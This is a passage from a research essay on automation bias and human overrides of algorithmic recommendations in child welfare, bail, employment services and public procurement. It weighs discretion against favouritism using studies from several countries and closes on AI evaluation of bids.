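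Familiarity with a system could have the opposite effect from training. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that perform well. Most participants in these experiments used the software once, for less than an hour, while pilots and doctors, among whom researchers have found automation bias most often, use reliable automation every day. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

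If that holds for officials, better software will give them fewer wrong recommendations but make them less likely to notice each one. The one-off surveys cannot test this, though records of real casework over several years might.

### What changes when the task is a bid

None of these experiments tested people who evaluate bids for public contracts. How far the results apply to them probably depends on which part of the evaluation the software does.

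Checking whether a bid includes a safety certificate is like checking an emissions figure against a table, because the evaluator can open the annex and look. The main danger is that the evaluator will accept a wrong warning to save effort, especially if accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification. An agency could reduce this danger by making both choices take the same effort.

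Judging a plan for building a bypass through the flood season is more like choosing among the three teachers. There is no answer key, and the evaluator has to weigh a score against other evidence. Here selective adherence is a more plausible worry than blind obedience. An evaluator who already believes Bid A's builder always finishes late may accept a low AI score for its timetable but look for faults in an equally low score for a firm she admires. She may be right about the builder, but the rules allow her to use its record only if the agency announced past performance as a factor.

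An evaluator working from a summary of a 600-page bid can be in the same position as the caseworkers. If she has an hour, she cannot check most of the summary, and her confidence in it may have little to do with its accuracy. Whether she should rely on it then depends more on how often such summaries are wrong, which the agency can measure but she can't, than on how vigilant she is.

Evaluators have protections that the people in these experiments lacked. They usually work with colleagues, write down their reasons and know that a losing bidder may challenge the result. But these protections depend on the evaluators reaching their views separately. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness in a bid when they read it in full. If they work independently, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they instead read the same AI summary, which leaves the weakness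 out, and each then has a 60% chance of missing it, both will miss it 36% of the time.

Beck and colleagues point to a similar problem in research that uses agreement between reviewers as a measure of quality. Reviewers who have seen the same AI suggestions may agree because they share its mistakes. In a British tender, a moderator who saw matching scores from two such evaluators might reasonably, but wrongly, take them as a sign that both had read the bid well.

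## Do officials improve on the algorithm when they overrule it?

People in the experiments accepted a lot of wrong advice, but they also rejected good advice. A more suspicious reviewer can therefore catch more mistakes and still make worse decisions overall. Overrides (decisions that depart from the system's recommendation) improve results only if enough of them are right.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

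Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a bidder is financially sound enough to stay in a tender. The system is right with probability *a*. The reviewer rejects correct advice with probability *c* and wrong advice with probability *w*. Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, and the share of correct final decisions is

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

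Suppose a system advises an official on a yes-or-no decision and is right with probability *a*. If she overrules correct advice with probability *c* and wrong advice with probability *w*, she decides correctly with probability *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. The system alone would be right with probability *a*, so her review helps only if (1 − *a*)*w* is greater than *ac*, which means that more than half of her overrides have to be right.

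Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors. If she rejects 5% of its correct advice, their combined accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, a small improvement. If she rejects 10%, combined accuracy falls to 0.86, and the agency would do better without her, even though she still catches half the errors.

The more accurate a system is, the less of its correct advice a reviewer can reject before she adds more errors than she removes. For a reviewer who catches half of all errors, the limit is about 21% of the correct advice from a system that is 70% accurate, 5.6% at 90% accuracy, and only 0.5%, or one correct recommendation in 200, at 99%. Even a reviewer who caught every error of the 99% system would make decisions less accurate overall if she rejected more than about 1% of its correct advice.

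Reviewers can be right less often and still improve on the algorithm when the errors they correct are much worse than the ones they introduce. If wrongly stopping a benefit is four times as bad as wrongly paying it, a reviewer who cancels stop orders does more good than harm as long as more than one cancellation in five is right. But the formula overstates how much reviewers help when there are more than two options, because an official who rightly rejects the software's choice among five bids may still pick the wrong one of the other four.

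### Why officials rarely overrule

Polish job centres used a profiling system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. It scored each person using 24 pieces of information. Around 30% ended up in a group that received little help in practice. Clerks could overrule the system, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in early statistics they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

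Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases. Officers can raise the rating but not lower it, so the figure doesn't show how often they thought it was too high.

A low override rate does not by itself prove automation bias, because the right rate depends on how accurate the system is. If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will overrule it in 1% of cases. If it is right only 70% of the time, a reviewer who overrules it in 1% of cases has caught at most one error in 30.

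In Poland there are other signs that the advice was poor. The state audit office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. So clerks probably accepted advice they should have checked, but hardly out of faith in the computer, and training them to be more sceptical would have achieved little. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software also recorded each override and required a typed justification.

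*How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the Polish system, criticises earlier research for focusing on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on software. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself also affect how well front-line staff can oversee a system.

Fear of blame has a similar effect in American courts. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it.

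Override rates also don't measure officials' influence over the inputs. Polish clerks asked each person about their main obstacle to returning to work and had to match the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk could change the result by choosing a different option, and the statistics would not show an override.

### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

Agencies rarely know which of their system's recommendations were wrong, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found out by accident. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, that estimates the risk to the children. The highest-risk cases are also flagged, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close them.

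A fault in the tool's first version made some database queries return zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers seem to have noticed many of the scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, but only around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations largely supported their decisions. The county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families it investigated, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

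The evidence on mistaken flags is more mixed. Workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests they resisted the mistakes to some extent. A later paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the mistakenly flagged cases with similar cases that had no flag. Workers were more likely to investigate the mistakenly flagged ones, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Both results can be true if workers gave mistaken flags less weight but didn't ignore them. Only 41 cases were flagged by mistake, so neither result is firm.

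Whether the fault made a score wrong depended partly on the type of case, so families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than even their corrected scores suggested. The county also learned the outcome only for families it investigated.

This kind of fault was also unusually easy to catch. The workers had heard the call and could open the correct records, and many had screened calls for years before the tool arrived. A very low score looks odd if the file lists three earlier investigations. There is no such clue when a model has the right facts but weights them wrongly. The study is therefore good evidence that officials can catch faulty data, but not that they forecast better than a working algorithm.

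Workers also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. If the tool had picked the same number of cases by itself, the county would have investigated 66% of the reports involving Black children and 51% of the others. Workers who used the tool investigated 62% and 53%. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the gap narrowed because workers relied partly on information other than the scores, not because they treated the scores of Black and other children differently. The workers' decisions were not necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows the true risk in the cases they closed.

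### Judges who overrule risk scores

Better evidence on how officials compare with a working algorithm comes from American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

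Only released defendants can commit what the study calls misconduct, which is missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the judge or the algorithm was right. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if none would have.

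Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's rota. Defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The method has three steps:

1. Take all the defendants below a certain risk score. Some judges release nearly all of them, and their cases show roughly how the whole group behaves, including the people whom a stricter judge would have detained. The researchers drew a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a judge who releases everyone in the group.
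2. Repeat this for many risk scores. This gives an estimate of how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm released any given share of defendants.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A lenient judge then doesn't look unskilled merely for releasing more people.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

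Misconduct alone is a fair measure of the judges' decisions, because the law allowed them to consider nothing else. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new violent offences, or the social cost of each type of misconduct.

However, the judges had little chance to gain information the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted under five minutes. An official who has read a bid in full and questioned the bidder has more information. Such an official also has several lawful aims, so in a similar study of contract awards it would be hard to tell whether the official had made a bad forecast or had a different priority.

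### Swedish caseworkers and a choice of aims

This problem arises at Sweden's public employment service, which uses an algorithm to predict whether an unemployed person will soon find work without help. The algorithm recommends that people with good prospects search on their own, and that the others join a programme such as job-search coaching or training. No one can observe how people in the programmes would have fared without them. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied the method from the bail study to 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers picked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so they were matched with caseworkers almost at random.

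Caseworkers overruled the algorithm in 13.5% of cases. The people they left to search alone were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than the people the algorithm would have chosen. Only a fifth of the caseworkers did better than the algorithm. On average, caseworkers did slightly better than random choice according to Rambjer's results table, but slightly worse according to a sentence in the text.

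The algorithm was only modestly more accurate than chance. According to the employment service, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The service had also made the algorithm's recommendations worse by adding cut-offs that changed with the length of unemployment. Even so, fewer than 5% of caseworkers were more accurate than the algorithm's original scores.

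But the people who most need help are not always those who benefit most from it. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20% chance of finding work without a programme and 22% with it, while another has a 50% chance without it and 65% with it. The algorithm would give the only available place to the first. A caseworker who wanted to get as many people as possible into work would give it to the second, and this would count against her in the comparison above.

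Rambjer therefore also looked at employment among all jobseekers, with or without a programme. Raising a caseworker's override rate from zero to the average reduced the share of their jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after a year, though some programmes may take longer than that to help people find work. On the evidence so far, the caseworkers' overrides directed help less well to those who needed it and did not get more people into jobs.

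Caseworkers spread the programmes more evenly between immigrants and natives than the algorithm did. The algorithm recommended them for 16% of immigrants and 7% of natives, a larger gap than the two groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned them to 15% of immigrants and 13% of natives. Their overrides lowered employment among natives within six months and made no clear difference to employment among immigrants. Whether the overrides were an improvement depends on how much the government values equal access.

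### People and AI in 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks beyond the courts and the employment service. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone.

This standard is hard to meet, because people using an AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone, as the caseworkers in Los Angeles did when they used a moderately accurate chatbot.

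The average also hides differences between tasks. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the results, combining people with AI was most promising when people did the task better than the AI, and when the task was to create something. When the AI was better to begin with, adding a person tended to reduce accuracy. The simple formula would suggest this, since a reviewer who is weaker than the system will usually reject too much correct advice.

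Vaccaro and colleagues included only studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of those experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so their average is a historical baseline. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so overrides should be harmful more often where the task has a right answer. The newer studies from Sweden and Los Angeles are consistent with this, although the Swedish algorithm was fairly crude.

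### What the better reviewers know

The judges who beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the judges who beat the algorithm gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

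Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the data available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever they added was useful, but the weaker judges did worse than the model, like the clinicians in Goldberg's study.

The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

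Swedish caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search coaching. The table covers the people they left to search alone instead, and compares the share who found full-time work within six months to the 55.6% Rambjer would expect if caseworkers chose at random.

| Caseworker's reason | People | Share in full-time work, compared with 55.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some extent, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
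| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already receiving help through their employer and union | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| On the board of a company, so not eligible | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Did not want the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

Caseworkers did best when they knew a specific fact that the algorithm lacked, such as a job offer. Their general impression of someone's prospects also helped, but much less. They did worst when they let people decline the programme even though they could have insisted. Caseworkers had reasons other than a forecast for leaving company directors and people with other help out of the programme, so the figures for those groups should not be counted as forecasting errors.

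In both studies, the better officials had about as much experience as their colleagues. The judges who beat the algorithm were far less likely than the other judges to have worked in law enforcement. The better Swedish caseworkers were paid about the same as their colleagues but overruled the algorithm less often. Angelova and colleagues also cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overruled a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees.

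Public pressure does not seem to help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more closely just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behaviour.

In contracting, the closest equivalent to the Swedish job offer is a fact such as the resignation of the builder's best site manager. An official who knows about the resignation has a good reason to depart from a forecast made before it happened. An official who only feels that the firm is unreliable may be right, but the evidence for trusting such feelings is weaker.

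An agency would struggle to find out which of its officials overrule the algorithm well. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and its estimates were still too imprecise to rate most judges individually. Few contracting officials will award that many comparable road contracts in a career. Agencies have a better chance of learning which reasons for overriding the algorithm tend to be good, because they can pool many officials' decisions, as Rambjer did.

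## Does discretion in contracting bring better value or favouritism?

An official who hears that a builder's best site manager has resigned can use this fact only if the rules let her. Economists have studied what happens when the law gives officials more freedom to act on such information, often by comparing contracts just above and just below the value at which stricter rules begin.

### What strict rules keep out

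In 1990 Steven Kelman, a Harvard professor who later ran US federal procurement policy, argued that American procurement rules were designed mainly to prevent abuse and made ordinary purchases worse. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) quotes his complaint that the rules "misdirected the behavior of the many to stop the abuses of the few".

One of Kelman's concerns was past performance. A homeowner whose roofer did a poor job will not hire him again, but strict rules can force a public buyer to rehire a contractor that did poor work. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) describes an Italian rule that the award criteria must concern the bid and not the firm. Under this rule, an official could not mark down a builder for finishing its last road a year late.

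Suppliers also behave differently when good work can win them the next job. A builder's willingness to answer the telephone and warn the agency early about a problem is much harder to write into a contract than the thickness of the asphalt. A buyer with discretion can reward it with later contracts. Strict procedures may instead favour firms that have mastered them.

Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis argued in 2001 that fixed-price contracts suit simple projects that the buyer can describe fully in advance, while cost-plus contracts suit complex ones whose designs will probably change. Under a fixed-price contract the builder keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to control costs. But if the design changes, the two sides have to renegotiate when the builder is already on site and hard to replace. Under a cost-plus contract the buyer pays the builder's actual costs plus a fee,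 so the builder has less reason to economise, but changes are easier to agree. An auction works well when firms compete on a fixed price for a settled design, but a buyer whose design is unsettled has more to gain from negotiating with a builder it trusts.

### A mountain road with too much rock

The lowest bid can become the most expensive. Suppose three firms each offer a fixed price to build a mountain road as designed, and quote a rate for removing any rock beyond the amount in the agency's survey. The agency compares only the fixed prices. The survey turns out to be wrong, and the builder has to remove an extra 100,000 cubic metres of rock, which the agency must pay for at the builder's quoted rate.

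| | Firm X | Firm Y | Firm Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $50 million | $52 million | $54 million |
| Rate for extra rock, per cubic metre | $120 | $80 | $40 |
| Cost of 100,000 extra cubic metres | $12 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| Final cost | $62 million | $60 million | $58 million |

Firm X wins the auction but costs $4 million more than Firm Z would have. X may have examined the hillside, guessed that the survey was wrong, and bid low on the price that decided the auction because it expected to recover the money by charging for the rock.

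X is still the right choice if there is less than 50,000 cubic metres of extra rock. An engineer who has built in the same valley might have good reason to expect more, and with enough discretion she could recommend Z. The agency could also have written a better rule, for example by adding the cost of 100,000 extra cubic metres to every bid before comparing them. Such a rule would account for extra rock, but not for a change that nobody foresaw.

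An official whose cousin owns Firm Z could also recommend it, and could give the same written reasons as the engineer. Auditors would struggle to tell the two recommendations apart before the digging started, and possibly even afterwards.

### Pakistani stationery and small American contracts

In Punjab, Pakistan, Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran a field experiment with about 600 procurement officers, who bought everyday goods such as stationery for public offices. Government accountants normally had to approve the officers' purchases. The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group got more authority and had to give the accountants less paperwork, another was offered a bonus for good performance, a third got both, and the fourth continued as before.

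Extra authority alone reduced prices by about 9% without reducing quality, while the bonus had little effect on average. Authority helped most where the accountant often delayed approvals until the end of the financial year, so the rules that protected taxpayers from the officers had also exposed them to the accountants. VoxDev's *Autonomy* recommends combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase.

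Random assignment makes this the most convincing evidence that discretion can save money. But pen prices are easy to compare, and the experiment doesn't show that officers can judge a plan for building a road.

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compares Italian public works projects on either side of a legal threshold. Officials had to hold an open auction for projects above the threshold, but below it they could more easily restrict bidding to firms they chose to invite. Projects just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so a sudden difference in outcomes is probably due to the rules. With discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the results were no worse and may have been better. Kelman would expect repeat wins if buyers were rewarding good builders, but they would also occur if buyers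 were rewarding friends.

The comparison fails if officials choose which side of the threshold a project falls on. *Procurement with Manipulation*, a later paper by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found that many Italian administrations adjusted contract values to stay just below such thresholds. This happened in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones. Decarolis and colleagues found no such distortion in their own Italian data, so it is unclear how much this problem affects the earlier result.

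Federal agencies may use simplified procedures for purchases below a set value, which lets the contracting officer work from informal quotations. Above that threshold, the officer normally has to write an evaluation plan, have a team score the proposals, negotiate with the best bidders, and risk a formal protest from the losers. The threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in the 2011 fiscal year. Rodrigo Carril could therefore compare contracts in that range before and after the change, using contracts of other sizes to allow for general trends.

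| Measure | Change when simplified procedures became available | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications after the award | 0.07 fewer per contract | 7.5% lower |
| Cost overrun | $2,800 less | 32% lower |
| Delay | 5.7 days less | 7% lower |
| Chance of termination | 0.1 percentage points lower | 7.5% lower |
| Chance of an award in the last week of the fiscal year | 0.88 percentage points lower | 10% lower |

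The last measure is included because earlier research found that contracts agencies sign in the year-end rush tend to be worse. All five measures improved, but the gains are modest. A saving of $2,800 is about 2% of a $125,000 contract, and an index combining the five measures rose by only 0.03 standard deviations.

The measures describe how smoothly a contract ran, not whether the agency got something good. Carril checked this against 390 federal IT projects and found that contracts with better scores on his index tended to belong to projects that the agencies' technology chiefs rated more highly. The extra freedom also led to about 4,000 more contracts a year and over $500 million in additional spending, either on new purchases or on ones that officials had previously kept small to stay under the threshold. If the old rules had mainly stopped wasteful purchases, the added ones should have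 lowered average performance, but they did not.

Carril then built a model to estimate the best threshold, which came out at $345,000. In the model, the stricter procedures cost the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract, and officials who share the government's aims handle more than 82% of purchases. That figure of $345,000 is misleadingly precise, because the model divides officials into two types and counts what purchases are worth to agencies, not to citizens.

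The actual threshold is now $350,000. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised it from $250,000 as a routine adjustment for inflation, effective 1 October 2025 according to George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025). Carril's estimate of $345,000 is based on data from before the 2011 change, so it would be considerably higher in today's prices.

All these American contracts are small, so they are evidence about buying office equipment or a customised generator, and only indirectly about building a $50 million road.

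### Hungarian buyers and their friends

Hungary made a similar change in 2011 with much worse results. Agencies buying goods and services for less than 25 million forints, then about $90,000, no longer had to hold an open auction and could instead invite as few as three firms. Agencies used such high-discretion procedures for about 3.5% of contracts before the reform and more than half afterwards.

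Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, matched the contracts to the winning firms' accounts and to records of politicians among the firms' representatives. Relative to the agency's own estimate, prices were 9% higher just below the threshold than just above it, and the winners were about 32% less productive.

Those gaps exaggerate the effect of discretion, because agencies set their estimates strategically to get below the threshold. Agencies that would have picked weak firms anyway were especially keen to get below it. Szucs used contracts from before the reform to separate this sorting from the effect of the procedure itself, and estimated that discretion raised prices by 8% and reduced the winners' productivity by 12%. An alternative version of the model gave 6% and 10%.

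American and Hungarian officials both set the value of many contracts just under the threshold. Carril attributes the American pattern largely to officials avoiding paperwork. Hungarian officials presumably wanted to avoid it too, but they chose the high-discretion procedure more often when a bidder had links to the governing party. According to Szucs's model, they would also give up much more of a contract's value to use that procedure when such a firm was bidding. He estimates that the best threshold would have been about 6 million forints, or $21,000. The published version, Szucs (2024), *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, confirms that discretion raised prices, led to less productive winners and benefited connected firms.

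The Hungarian and American findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Szucs looked at the price when the agency awarded the contract, while Carril looked at what happened afterwards. On the mountain road, an official who chose Firm Z would look bad on the Hungarian measure, because she accepted a bid $4 million above the lowest. She would look good on the American one, because Z's price rose by only $4 million, while X's would have risen by $12 million. Neither measure gives the final cost, which is what taxpayers care about.

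This doesn't justify the Hungarian buyers' choices. A higher price could pay for a more capable firm, but they paid more for less productive ones. Szucs also studied goods and services rather than construction, so there were probably fewer surprises like the rock.

Czech evidence also suggests that taxpayers get little in return for favouritism. *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Baranek and Titl, 2024) found that favouring politically connected firms raised prices by 6% of a contract's estimated cost without improving quality. The effect was weaker when the European Union helped to pay and a higher level of government provided extra oversight. Discretion is different from favouritism, though, and may not raise prices. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) examined two Czech reforms that moved the thresholds for construction contracts,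 and found that contracts clustered at the thresholds but that greater discretion had no effect on final prices.

*Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization, Efficiency, and Rent-Seeking* examined purchases in Chile from 2019 to 2021, a period in which the government relaxed its limits on direct deals. The study found that discretion made purchasing much faster. Unit prices stayed the same in small contracts but rose in larger ones, where a favour is worth more.

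### Italy and the number of invited firms

The Italian study by Decarolis, Fisman, Pinotti and Vannutelli looks at corruption more directly than the others. Italy's internal security agency searched police records for the owners and managers of firms that had won public works contracts, and for the officials who ran the tenders. The researchers linked the results to over 200,000 building and road tenders from 2000 to 2016.

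In the study, a firm counts as "investigated" if the police had opened a formal corruption inquiry into at least one of its owners or managers. That person may never have been charged, or may have been acquitted. But corruption convictions are rare in Italy, where a case has to pass through three levels of court before a time limit expires, so counting only convictions would miss a great deal of corruption. About 17% of the contracts went to investigated firms.

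The results depend on the kind of discretion:

- When officials invited the legally required number of firms and negotiated with them, investigated firms were no more likely to win than in an open auction.
- When officials invited too few firms, an investigated firm was 1.9 percentage points more likely to win, an increase of 11%.
- When officials scored bids on quality as well as price, an investigated firm was 1 percentage point more likely to win, an increase of 6%.

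The increase for quality scoring is the most relevant to a best-value tradeoff, because officials exercise the same sort of judgement there. They can abuse it before any bid arrives. In 2007 Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the convictions of officials and business owners in Santa Maria Capua Vetere, near Naples. The officials had written tenders on the advice of favoured firms, for example by awarding points for a specific brand of machinery. The Albanian prosecutors allege that requirements were tailored in a similar way.

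Yet tenders with quality scoring also had smaller cost overruns, and negotiated tenders had shorter delays, which Decarolis and colleagues interpret as a sign of better execution. Award prices were higher in both, as they would be for Firm Z.

Officials under suspicion were 2.9 percentage points more likely than others to use one of the two riskier methods, quality scoring or negotiation with too few firms. But these methods were 1.9 percentage points less common in municipalities where at least one official was under suspicion. The researchers suggest that honest superiors limit discretion where they expect officials to abuse it. If so, simply comparing municipalities would make discretion look safer than it is, because the riskiest ones use it least. The main results avoid much of this problem because they are based on comparisons between tenders that the same authority ran.

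Italy gradually raised the limit for negotiated contracts from €300,000 to €1 million by 2011, and the share of tenders that used negotiation rose from 10% in 2006 to 60% in 2012. Officials invited enough firms in 83% of the negotiated tenders. The researchers calculate that the reform reduced delays by 14% and increased the number of investigated winners by only 0.05%. They conclude that Italy's rules were probably too strict, and that competition among suppliers gives a government most of the benefits of discretion with little extra corruption. Decarolis and colleagues draw the same conclusion about competition in the version published in 2025.

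Police data may understate the link between negotiated tenders and corruption. Investigations usually start with a complaint from a losing bidder, and a negotiated tender has fewer losers. A corrupt official can also avoid inviting firms that are likely to complain. The police may therefore know less about firms that win mainly by negotiation.

### Does it depend on the state?

Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022), in *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, compared procurement across 187 countries. They asked more than 1,200 lawyers, builders and officials about the same hypothetical contract, worth $2.5 million, to resurface 20 kilometres of road. The respondents described what the law required, what agencies did in practice, and how often such projects involved bribery, delays or poor work.

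Countries with stricter laws did not have better results overall. Stricter laws were associated with better results where the public sector had low capacity and worse results where it had high capacity. The study measured capacity mainly by the population's education.

They explain this with a model of two bidders. One is an insider who can pay a bribe, and the other is an outsider who cannot, for example because American law forbids it. Under strict rules, the agency must accept the lowest bid, however poor the firm's work. With discretion, it can exclude a firm for low quality, but no court or auditor can verify the quality. An honest agency uses this discretion to exclude bad firms, while a corrupt one excludes a good outsider, says its work was poor, and collects the insider's bribe.

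A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Let *h* be the share of purchases that honest, competent officials handle. Discretion gains *g* on each of those and loses *l* on each of the others, so it is worthwhile if

*hg* > (1 − *h*)*l*

If officials use discretion well in 82% of purchases, as Carril estimates for the United States, discretion brings better value overall as long as a bad purchase loses less than about 4.5 times what a good one gains. If they use it well in only half, a bad purchase must lose less than a good one gains. The share used well may need to be higher for large contracts, because they offer more to steal.

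The cross-country pattern is only a correlation, and countries with capable officials differ from the rest in many other ways. Bosio and her co-authors acknowledge that they lack the kind of natural experiment that other studies have. Their results also come from experts' opinions of a hypothetical road, although the results agree with two outside measures of road quality, including how fast people can drive across large cities at night.

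Two of the single-country studies fit the pattern poorly. Pakistan has much lower levels of education than Hungary, yet discretion saved money in Punjab and wasted it in Hungary. In Punjab it let officers avoid accountants who held up purchases, while in Hungary it let some buyers avoid competition. A government deciding whether to loosen a rule should therefore ask what its officials will do with the freedom and whether the people who enforce the rule are any better, neither of which can be learned from national averages for education.

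The survey found that officials in capable states were usually stricter in practice than their laws required. For example, they published documents that no law required. Across the whole sample, stricter practice went with better results. This suggests that discretion works best among officials who already have good habits, and copying another country's looser law will not give officials those habits.

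According to the World Bank, the law in about half of OECD countries gives officials more discretion over contracts below a certain value. This limits what a corrupt official can steal. It also leaves officials with less discretion over large, complicated projects, where Bajari and Tadelis thought negotiation was most useful.

### Officials, rules and software

All of these studies compare officials who have more discretion with officials who have less. They help to show when an official's judgement is worth having, but not whether a capable AI system could supply the same judgement. No study yet seems to have compared a fixed rule, an official and an AI system on the same public contracts and followed the work to completion.

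Some of the benefit of discretion may come from avoiding paperwork and delays rather than from better judgement. The Punjab officers had less of both, and Carril's $12,800 per contract is largely the cost of complying with procedures. If software could draft the evaluation plan and prepare the file in an afternoon, strict rules would be cheaper to follow. The case for exempting contracts from them would then be weaker, because the agency would get some of the savings without giving anyone more freedom to favour a friend.

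The engineer's advantage on the mountain road is that she can forecast rock conditions. Software with access to geological surveys and the records of a few hundred earlier projects might forecast them better, and might also detect that Firm X often charges heavily for extras. How accurately AI can evaluate whole bids is a separate question.

Rewarding good suppliers is hard to automate well. A system could add points for past performance, and it would apply them more evenly than officials do. But once suppliers know what earns points, they can concentrate on that and neglect the rest. An official can reward something nobody thought to measure, such as a builder's warning about a fault in the agency's design.

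In the model of the two bidders, software that could recognise poor work and not take bribes would be most valuable where officials are least trustworthy, while human discretion does best where they are most trustworthy. But corrupt officials could also control the software, as critics of Albania's plan pointed out. A government whose officials are honest enough to run the software properly might also be able to trust them to award the contracts.

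A direct comparison would be feasible for medium-sized contracts. An agency could randomly assign tenders to the lowest-price rule, to an official, or to an official with an AI system's recommendation, and record the system's own choice in every case. Once the work was finished, it would need to compare final costs, delays, quality and the winners' political connections. Award prices alone would be misleading, because they would make Firm X look like the best choice for the mountain road.

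## Can AI evaluate bids, and who must judge them?

The US Army has come close to running such a comparison, though little was learned from it. While choosing a contractor to support weapons testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, it asked an analyst to find out whether an AI platform called FAST TRACK could help with future awards, and the analyst used it to evaluate the three real bids. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* reports that the whole evaluation board met to look at one of the reports, which the government later described to a court as "not useable". Nobody has published a count of the mistakes in the reports or of those the board made by itself. A losing bidder challenged the award in court, and the case has become the main American test of how far officials may rely on AI when they judge bids.

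### How well models rate other people's writing

Published tests of language models on real tenders are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which a model rates text and researchers compare its ratings with people's. In an influential early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to compare pairs of chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

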